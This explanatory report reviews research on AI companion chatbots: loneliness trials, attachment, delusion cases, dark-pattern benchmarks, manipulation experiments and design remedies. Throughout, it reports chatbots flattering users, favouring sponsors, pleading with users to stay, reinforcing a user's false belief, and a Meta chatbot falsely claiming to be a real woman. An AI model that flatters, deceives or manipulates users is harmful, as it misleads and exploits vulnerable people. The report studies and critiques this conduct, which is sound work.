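Trust becomes a means of exploitation when someone else profits from the errors it allows. One sign is that the errors consistently lean in one direction. A chatbot that recommends the wrong hay fever tablet at random is unreliable, but if it keeps recommending its sponsor's tablet, someone is making money from the user's trust. The persuasive chatbots in the book experiment by Salvi's team kept recommending sponsored books in the same way. Measuring over-reliance alone can't distinguish an unreliable chatbot from one that favours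 its sponsor, because their users may be equally trusting and equally mistaken.

Warmth is an intermediate case. A companion company profits from a warm manner because customers like it, but gains nothing from the additional factual errors that warmth causes. If the company knows about those errors and leaves them in to keep the product appealing, it is making users put up with them for its own profit.

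Jones and colleagues instructed their unhelpful model to argue for false answers, so their experiments also indicate what a deliberate deceiver could achieve. Of the tactics the models and human advisers used, flattery was most strongly associated with success.

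## What long use does to people, and who is most affected

Most experiments on flattery, farewells and trust last an hour or less, but the people critics worry about most talk to a chatbot for months. Whether a company that sells companion chatbots is exploiting these people depends partly on how such long use affects them. A product that people return to every night may be helping them, wasting their time or making them worse off.

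Randomised trials give the best evidence of cause, but they are usually short, and no ethics board would let researchers try to make people dependent. Longitudinal surveys follow people for longer and can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but the participants choose how much they use the product. A one-time survey can't show which came first. Companies' logs cover far more people and show how often a type of conversation happens, but not what happened to the users afterwards. Case reports are the weakest evidence of how common a harm is or what caused it, but they are often the first sign that it exists.

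### Quick relief

The main evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, who later studied farewells. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an assistant built for tasks. De Freitas and colleagues also reported that a companion reduced loneliness over a week.

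Uneven dropout makes the result less certain. In one comparison, 23% of the people assigned to the chatbot left the study, compared with 14% of the control group. If the people who disliked the chatbot left, the results from those who remained would overstate how much it helped. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching participants on demographics, but people of the same age and sex can feel differently about a chatbot.

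A trial at the University of British Columbia had less favourable results. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students did one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

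The human partners had an advantage because each pair met briefly in person before texting. It is also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. But the trial doesn't contradict the finding of quick relief. Li, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that people report feeling better right after a chat, and compared the effect to eating candy. The relief apparently didn't make people less lonely after two weeks.

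### Three weeks of Replika and four of ChatGPT

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for 21 days. Overall, Replika neither helped nor harmed their social health and relationships, but people who anthropomorphised it more reported that it had affected their social lives more. Seeing a chatbot as a person may make it more influential, or people who enjoyed Replika may have given higher answers to both questions.

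The largest trial of ChatGPT was a joint project by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, covering more than 300,000 messages. Each person got one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open). The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

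None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever version they had. Nobody was assigned to heavy use, so loneliness may have led to more chatting, and the result doesn't prove that heavy use does harm. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't fully solve this problem, since someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

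The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people better or worse off than four weeks without it. It can show that people fared about the same with an engaging voice as with plain text.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that comes closer to testing social reward hacking, which Hannah Rose Kirk described in an earlier paper. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

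A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking and added a multiple of it while the model wrote:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the direction, λ is the dose and h′ is the altered state. At λ = 0 the model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaved as usual. At λ = 1 it joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, and told the user more and more about itself. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Users would find it harder to override the dose by asking the model to behave differently than to override an instruction in a prompt.

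The team assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK policy. In a second study, 1,506 others had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

At first, people found the warm, relationship-seeking versions much more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. People didn't find the warm versions more helpful at any stage. This is evidence of a problem with preference training, since ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will like a warm manner after a month.

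Attachment, however, increased. Users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. Over the month, this sadness grew while they felt less understood by the AI. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which also happens in addiction, though they don't claim that their participants were addicted. Most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the model.

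The effects were strongest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5), and people liked the most relationship-seeking version less. The team scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and put the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28, already more than halfway to the level with the strongest effects.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell. In 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell. That figure is hard to interpret, because ratings wobble from week to week and chance alone would put a good many people in the group. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative, and the team expresses it as a number needed to harm:

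number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The number needed to harm was 23 for relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones, meaning the pattern was about four percentage points more common. It was 11, or about nine points, for people who had both a relationship-seeking model and personal conversations, compared with those who had neither. The "harm" here is a pattern in questionnaire answers, not an illness.

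After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, though that comparison wasn't randomised. Comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the personal conversations did no harm and the policy conversations did some good.

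The trial therefore gives causal evidence that a warmer manner makes people want more without improving their lives, but it didn't find the long-term harm that the definition of social reward hacking also requires. Ten minutes a day with a research model is also mild exposure compared with hours a night with a companion the user chose.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study long use by taking the product away from habitual users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether people had used their ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

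The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to using AI. Most of them (84.4%) had used AI mainly for productivity rather than company. They described asking friends and colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT.

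*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) adds some reasons for caution. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects three times as large as the one they found, and a small effect that just reaches significance in such a trial is often an overestimate. The main analysis also departed from their preregistered plan, though the planned analysis gave similar estimates. Only 500 people finished the two-week phase, and about 81% of the two-week group kept to the ban.

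If the result holds up, a chatbot can reduce human contact without flattering users or pleading with them to stay. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT how to fix a tap instead of ringing her father. This isn't human hacking, because the chatbot uses no cue to exploit her and the company may not know that she didn't call him. But studies that compare a warm chatbot with a plain one could miss this loss of contact, because both could cause it.

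### Why the results differ

The trials disagree less than their headlines do, because they compared different things.

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One session to a week | Other solitary activities, a human stranger | Less loneliness, about as much relief as a stranger gave |
| UBC | Two weeks | Texting a student, keeping a journal | No better than the journal |
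| Replika trial | Three weeks | Word games | No overall effect |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | No significant differences |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Warmer or colder versions | More attachment, no change in loneliness |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | One day without AI | Slightly less loneliness without AI |

A chatbot compares well with an evening of YouTube but poorly with a new acquaintance, and which comparison is appropriate depends on the user. Someone housebound at three in the morning may have only YouTube as an alternative, whereas a first-year student lives among hundreds of possible friends. The purpose of the product matters too. The review of attachment cites a six-week study in which a companion designed for wellness improved college students' well-being compared with that of students who weren't assigned the app.

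Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app company's website, reconciles the findings by saying that companions ease loneliness in the moment, while heavier use is associated with more loneliness over months. This describes the studies well, but time is a doubtful explanation because the shorter and longer studies also differed in design. The experiments that found relief randomly assigned people to the chatbot, while the longest study let people choose.

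### A year of surveys

In the longest study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the surveys were four months apart and that 26% to 30% of people in each one said they used chatbots socially.

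When people's social use of chatbots increased, they tended to become lonelier afterwards, but only when the study measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, and chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is at least as good as the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, and both could be true.

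Two other studies suggest harm, though their designs leave room for doubt. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Companions may be displacing friends, but the same pattern could appear if users' friendships were ending for other reasons. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared what companion users wrote online before and after they started with what similar non-users wrote. The users' posts came to express more emotion and more interest in other people, but also more grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching users with similar non-users can't rule out that whatever led the users to download a companion that month also caused these changes.

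### Confiding in a companion

The most widely reported study of AI companions, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also shared their chats, which contained more than 460,000 messages. The title and date given here are those of an earlier version; the study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

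In a study of chatbot users by Zhang and colleagues, only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their favourite chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, by about as much as single people differed from people in relationships. The link also appeared when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions or chat logs instead. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the survey data, so heavy use was not in itself a bad sign.

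The evidence about confiding is weaker. Among people who used the chatbot mainly for companionship, those who disclosed more to it reported lower well-being. The pattern was no longer statistically clear when the researchers identified companionship seekers from people's descriptions, and they couldn't estimate it from the chat logs. The finding therefore depends on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main purpose.

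The study can't establish cause, as the paper acknowledges, because everyone answered once and low well-being may have come first. The chats make that quite plausible. Of the conversations in which people revealed the most, 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. People in that state have more to confide, whatever effect confiding has on them. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the data, because loneliness was one of six questions in the well-being score and a single survey can't show that anything got worse.

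### Counting the serious cases

Averages can hide a small number of people who come to serious harm. Researchers need the companies' logs to find them. OpenAI's early study of its logs, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In October 2025 the company published estimates of the share of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column of the table below applies those rates to the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026.

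| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

The groups may overlap, and the rates may have changed along with the models. Rare conditions are also hard to count. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about five of every seven people in the first row would be there by mistake. The software could also miss people who hide their symptoms.

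The first two rows are not counts of people ChatGPT has harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a product with a billion users will have many users with psychosis even if it never affects anyone's mind. The third row is more relevant, but attachment isn't harmful in itself. The table shows how many people a chatbot's behaviour could help or hurt when they are most vulnerable.

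Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for disempowerment, such as confirming a user's false picture of reality, in fewer than one in a thousand. That could still mean several hundred in every million conversations. We can't tell from this figure how many people were harmed, because one user in a crisis may have dozens of such conversations, and the researchers judged the potential for harm from the text alone.

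These rates are for general assistants, where personal conversations are a small share of use. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Serious cases could be more common on companion apps, but no comparable figures from those companies are available.

### Delusions that grow in conversation

The severe cases that have attracted the most attention involve people who developed delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times described one in August 2025. A Canadian man with no history of mental illness spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about what he believed was a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He asked it more than 50 times whether the idea was real, and it kept reassuring him. He began to recover after he described the discovery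 to another chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop to explain such cases. The user offers a suspicion or a grand idea, and the chatbot, which tends to agree, takes it seriously. The user becomes more confident, and the next message reflects that confidence. Because the chatbot's replies depend on the whole conversation so far, each agreement makes another more likely. Meanwhile, the user may talk less to friends who would object. Gemini had none of that conversation history, which may be why it answered differently.

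The experiments on sycophancy support some steps in the loop, since they show that models often give in to persistent users and that flattery makes people surer they are right. No experiment has tested the whole loop, because trying to induce a delusion would be unethical. The cases also can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Mania, for example, makes people talk more and sleep less, so 300 hours of chatting could be a symptom as well as a cause. It is reasonable to conclude that a chatbot can strengthen and shape a delusion, but how often it starts one is unknown. Some of the most serious cases, including deaths, have led to lawsuits.

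### When a companion changes or disappears

A company can alter or withdraw an AI companion overnight. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app. Users wrote that partners they had known for years had become cold strangers, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide hotlines. Luka restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before the change. Another companion app, Soulmate, closed that September, and some users grieved for their companions as if they had died.

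The same thing has happened with a general assistant. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, enough people protested that the company quickly brought the old model back for paying users. Some of the protesters missed a useful tool, and others described losing a friend. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Forum posts come from the people who minded most, so the trial by Kirk and colleagues gives a better idea of how an ordinary group reacts. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once. Those who said goodbye also reported more sadness about conversations ending, 66 points against 36 for those who didn't. Politeness may explain some of the farewells, but it shouldn't by itself double the odds after a month.

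Grief shows that the companion mattered to the person. It doesn't show that the companion was bad for her, since people also grieve for good friends. But the prospect of grief gives the company power over her, because someone who dreads losing a companion will accept a higher price or a worse product to keep it.

### Who is more susceptible

Critics often assume that AI companions harm isolated people most. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes an argument by three researchers in Singapore that companions widen social inequality because well-connected people use them for practice while isolated people use them as a replacement. The survey by Zhang and colleagues offers some support for the claim that the two groups use companions differently. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and they confided in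 it more.

That survey did not find that the same use does isolated people more harm. The link between using AI for companionship and low well-being was about equally strong whether people had many close ties or few. In a formal test, the researchers judged any difference too small to matter, though the estimate was fairly uncertain. Companions didn't make up for a lack of friends, but they didn't appear to make that lack worse either. Isolated people may still be harmed more often, because more of them use companions this way.

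The evidence is stronger for people who trust the chatbot or feel drawn to it. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, these people showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, which agrees with the finding about anthropomorphism in the Replika trial. Researchers measured these traits but didn't assign them, so it is uncertain whether making a chatbot less attractive would protect anyone. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites other studies in which the effects varied with age, attachment style and patterns of use.

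The evidence on age is the weakest relative to the concern. Younger adults are more likely to seek companionship from AI. In the British sample, the odds of doing so fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 45-year-old's odds were about a third lower than a 25-year-old's. This doesn't show that AI companionship affects younger people more. The trials recruited adults and university students, so the claim that companions do more harm to children rests on what psychologists know about development and on individual cases. That is a reasonable presumption, but it is hard to test because researchers can't easily give companions to 13-year-olds in a trial.

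*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants in total. Loneliness fell a lot on average, but the results varied so much that they were also compatible with a substantial rise.

The claim that people prone to psychosis are at special risk rests on case reports and a plausible feedback loop, not on trials, because researchers have good reason to exclude such people from them. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review that grades the evidence, finds that dependency and the displacement of human contact are documented in some subgroups, but that nobody has yet measured how much of either chatbots cause across the whole population.

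## How products are tested and redesigned

Harm that takes months to develop is hard to catch before a product goes on sale, so testers mostly look for behaviour that might cause it. An outsider can use a chatbot and record what it does, send the underlying model thousands of test messages, or recruit people and measure whether the chatbot changes their decisions. The developer can also do all of that, as well as read the system prompt, search the logs and give a new feature to a random half of its users.

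### The 37 patterns

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties online, published the taxonomy *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* in May 2026. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) began with hundreds of patterns that earlier researchers had described in websites, games, robots and virtual reality. They kept those that could apply to a chatbot, worked out what form each might take, looked for examples in current products and sorted the remaining 37 into five groups.

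| Group | Patterns | Example from a general assistant | Example from a companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and memory | 9 | ChatGPT and Claude answer a question about decorating by asking for room sizes and a budget | None given |
| Misleading design | 8 | ChatGPT's break reminder gives "keep chatting" the most prominent button | Replika advertises "a companion that truly cares" |
| Engagement | 4 | ChatGPT ends a reply by teasing what it could reveal next | Replika rewards people for logging in every day |
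| Social and emotional connection | 7 | A chatbot agrees with a user's delusion | An app called Cute AI labels the exit "still leave cruelly" |
| Spending | 9 | ChatGPT counts down the messages left on its better model | Replika sends a blurred "romantic selfie" that only paying users can open |

Some of the examples are debatable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how to make sense of lab results, it answered and then offered to interpret the user's own report, advising her to leave out her name and ID number. In the taxonomy, this counts as "Safety Blackmail", a term for demanding extra information from someone under pressure, though a helpful nurse might make the same offer.

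The taxonomy can't show how often chatbots do these things. Joshi and colleagues call their examples "indicative demonstrations" because a chatbot may answer differently the next time. Some patterns are only forecasts. The researchers had no evidence of companies aiming advertisements at users in vulnerable moments, and had not yet seen a chatbot charge people to keep memories they already had. Luria told 404 Media that dark patterns are common and affect all the major chatbots, but confirming that would require counting how often they occur. The taxonomy doesn't measure harm either, since it gives an attractive avatar and a threat to erase a relationship one entry each.

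It works better as a checklist for designers. Joshi and colleagues would rule out a few patterns, including playing on users' emotions and sneaking in purchases, and would allow others with safeguards. They recommend that companies collect only the data a request needs, let conversations end naturally and show people how much time they have spent. They also recommend that companies let users switch off a chatbot's emotional manner, or perhaps have it off by default, and keep mentions of the user's relationship with the chatbot out of subscription offers.

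### How an automated test works

To count a behaviour, researchers usually build a benchmark, a standard set of tests that they can run on many models. It has four steps:

1. A fixed message, or a language model playing a user, gives the chatbot an opportunity to misbehave.
2. The chatbot replies.
3. A judge, usually another language model, compares the reply with a written definition of the behaviour.
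4. The score is the share of replies in which the judge found it.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested fourteen models for dark patterns, using 660 messages in six categories. They wrote the first messages by hand and used language models to produce the rest. Each model answered each message once, and three other models judged the answers. The judges found dark patterns in 48% of answers on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. "Sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text the user wanted summarised or rephrased, appeared in 79% of the relevant tests, and sycophancy in 13%.

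These models are now out of date, and the 48% figure doesn't describe ordinary use because Kran and colleagues wrote the messages to provoke bad behaviour. One category, harmful generation, includes responses such as helping with a crime, which need not manipulate the user. The paper also concludes that companies explicitly designed some models to favour their own products. Biased answers are consistent with that conclusion but can't prove it.

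Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) focus on companionship in *INTIMA*. They drew up a list of user behaviours from 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI, then had three models write 368 messages based on those behaviours. In one, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands her. The judge checks whether a reply strengthens the bond (for example, by professing feelings), sets a boundary (for example, by pointing her towards other people), or does both.

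All four models in the test strengthened the bond with the user more often than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist a romantic role, but with users who revealed a vulnerability it set boundaries about as rarely as Gemma-3. Kaffee and colleagues warn that models set fewer boundaries just when users most need them. Their results fit this better for Claude than for OpenAI's o3-mini, which did comparatively well with vulnerable users. The scoring also depends on a judgment about what good support looks like. The paper contrasts Claude telling someone with depression that it is "completely okay to not be okay right now" with Phi-4 suggesting a professional, but many people would want to hear both.

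### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes can distort a score badly when the behaviour is rare. If t is the true share of manipulative replies, s the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of innocent replies that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Suppose 5% of replies are manipulative, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It will flag 4.5% + 9.5% = 14% of all replies, nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged replies will not be manipulative. The ranking of models can still be correct if the judge makes the same mistakes with all of them, but it may not. In DarkBench, a Gemini judge found less bias towards the company's own brand in Gemini models than the other judges did.

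*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, combined 809 criteria from 26 sources. Claude Sonnet 5 played teenagers and adults in conversations of up to six turns with ten current models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the 48,540 conversations, and the paper reports more about its judge than most benchmark papers do.

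Human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Some agreement would happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With two possible verdicts and chance agreement of about 50%, κ is 0.667, which is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. When the judge assessed 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them.

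| Area | Tests for helpful behaviour that models passed | Tests for harmful behaviour that models passed |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Mental and emotional health | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

Current models are therefore better at offering support than at avoiding harmful behaviour such as excessive flattery. They also encouraged dependence more often when the user was a teenager. But the tests count a wide range of behaviour as harmful. For example, a model that analyses a student's data for her fails a learning test, although she may have asked for that. The simulated users were also designed to be pushy, so the results show how models behave under pressure. The researchers' reviewers rated that pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they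 checked.

### What a short test leaves out

*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation over several turns, criticises current safety tests for relying mainly on single replies. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) showed why this matters in *Beyond Small Talk*. They created simulated users with different worries, such as a fear of abandonment, and controlled how personal each message was, on a scale from public facts to emotional vulnerability. This let them send a model equally personal messages after different conversation histories and compare its replies.

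The conversation history changed how the model responded, especially whether it accepted or challenged the user's view of her situation. The amount of intimate material that had built up mattered more than its order or any one confession. The effect often lasted for several turns after the conversation had gone back to small talk. A model could therefore pass a test with a fresh conversation and behave differently with someone who has been confiding in it all evening. Even these test conversations are short and invented, however, and no benchmark of this kind reproduces a year of shared memories.

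### Testing with people

A benchmark also can't show whether a manipulative reply works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale of 0 to 100. About a third then read cards arguing for one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In half of these conversations, the model was told to manipulate, for instance through fear, guilt or false urgency. In the other half, it was told not to deceive anyone.

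Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a cash bonus. In the policy conversations, a judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two versions usually changed people's opinions and actions by similar amounts. Both were clearly more effective than the cards on investments and on some policy measures. On supplements, only the manipulative version made people more likely to switch sides.

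Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with people changing their minds less, while maligning other people was correlated with their changing them more. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to judge a product by counting manipulative phrases. In the companion apps' goodbyes, too, the pleas that sounded worst were not the ones that kept people talking longest.

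The experiments measured persuasion of every kind, so some participants may have changed their minds because Gemini gave them good reasons. The funds and supplements were fictional, and each participant had one conversation. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on Americans is a poor guide to how a product affects people worldwide. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship, romance and mental health, where attachment might matter most, for future work.

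### Reminding people that it is an AI

The simplest remedy is a notice that the chatbot is not a person. Zhang's team, who surveyed Character.AI users, recommended in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) that any system that encourages people to confide in it should make clear that it has no feelings and can't replace human care.

Such a notice matters a great deal to someone who has been misled. Joshi and colleagues describe a 76-year-old man who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman and had given him an address. Most companion users, however, know they are talking to an AI because they chose one. Experiments by Cheng's team showed that this knowledge does little to protect users from a chatbot's flattery.

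Repeated reminders may even do harm. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that telling an isolated person that her one source of support isn't human could make her feel more alone. People also confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them, so a reminder might encourage them to confide more. This argument rests on what is known about such users, not on a trial of reminders, but it is still a good reason to test reminders on lonely people before assuming they are harmless. Reminders cost a company almost nothing to add, but they interrupt role-play that users have asked for. Telling users at the start that the chatbot isn't human, and answering honestly whenever someone seems unsure, would protect people like the man in the Meta case with less risk.

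### Suggesting a break

ChatGPT shows some users a pop-up suggesting a break after a long session. According to 404 Media, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", which gives it a safety reason to suggest breaks. Kwok's results suggest that a break would help more if the user then started a new conversation, because returning to the old one brings back its history.

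Joshi and colleagues list this pop-up as a dark pattern. "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the way out is small plain text reading "This was helpful", which doesn't say that it closes anything. The criticism is fair, and a designer could fix the pop-up in minutes, but a better one may not get people to stop. Research on security warnings, reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), shows that people get used to repeated warnings, though varying the appearance slows this down.

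A break prompt that works reduces usage and some of the company's advertising revenue. Users may welcome it late at night but resent it in the middle of work. OpenAI could test this by showing the prompt to a random half of users in long sessions, then asking both halves the next day whether they were glad they had stopped or carried on.

### Making the chatbot less human-like

Companies can reduce human-like cues with a system prompt, as Ibrahim's team showed with Gemini. In the four-week British trial by Kirk's team, moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and colder versions produced less. Toning down a very effusive companion could therefore make users more attached to it.

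Colder wording would not necessarily prevent users from bonding with an AI companion. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that heavier use was associated with deeper companionship in all its analyses, and suggests that sustained interaction may be enough to form a bond, even without intimate disclosures. The study questions the usual assumption that people bond with AI companions mainly because the companions seem human.

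Removing the warmth is the remedy users want least, at least at first. In the British trial, though, the cold versions made up most of their disadvantage within a month. A company that removed the warmth would therefore lose most when people first try the product, which is when it competes for customers. The optional plain mode that Joshi and colleagues recommend is a much smaller commercial risk, but the people most attached to a companion are probably the least likely to turn it on.

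### Letting people leave

A plain goodbye is the best supported of these changes. In De Freitas's experiment, people who received one left almost at once, and the wellness app Flourish already says goodbye to its users this way.

A provider that lets users leave when they say goodbye loses at most a minute or two of use per farewell. It also avoids making users want to quit, as begging and grabbing did, though the "one more thing" hook did not have that effect. By saying goodbye, users have already said they want to leave. Some people who enjoy dramatic role-play may prefer a character who protests, and they could switch that on.

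It is also easy to check from outside, by sending an app a few hundred farewells and counting the replies meant to prolong the conversation.

### Admitting doubt and prompting a check

Over-reliance calls for different remedies. Steyvers's team found that phrases such as "I am not sure" can help people judge an answer when the wording matches the model's actual chance of being right. But these phrases also make a product look less authoritative than a rival that presents uncertain answers confidently, and if a chatbot hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones are less reliable.

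A more active approach is to interrupt people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that reads chatbot conversations and warns the user about dark patterns. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that made manipulative recommendations. One group had no help, two learned about dark patterns beforehand, and two got warnings when the tool detected a dark pattern. One group in each pair also had to write a response before continuing.

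Without help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. With live warnings, they followed 53.7%. When the live warnings also required a written response, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. Advance lessons did not significantly reduce compliance. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that writing a response is useless, but it gives no reason to require the extra work.

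The warnings apparently worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never did. They flagged only 4% of the sycophantic replies, which had the highest compliance rate, at 77%. By contrast, the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment by Salvi's team had helped people recognize manipulation more than resist it. A live warning may simply make people wary. Wariness helps them reject bad recommendations, but a good test must also measure how many sound ones the warning leads them to reject.

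Earlier studies of friction had mixed results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite experiments in which over-reliance fell when people had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. They also cite one in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In other studies, with 731 people in total, explanations helped only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. This finding favours a link to the exact paragraph of a source over a general instruction to verify important information.

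The dog runs separately because a provider has little reason to build a tool that counters the provider's own recommendations. The user therefore has to let a second program read her conversations. To reduce that privacy risk, the team chose a model that could eventually run on her own computer.

### Measuring something other than use

All these changes are easier for a company that doesn't reward its staff for keeping people online. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cares less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for. It also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are still a measure of engagement, and people who can't stop using an AI companion return regularly too.

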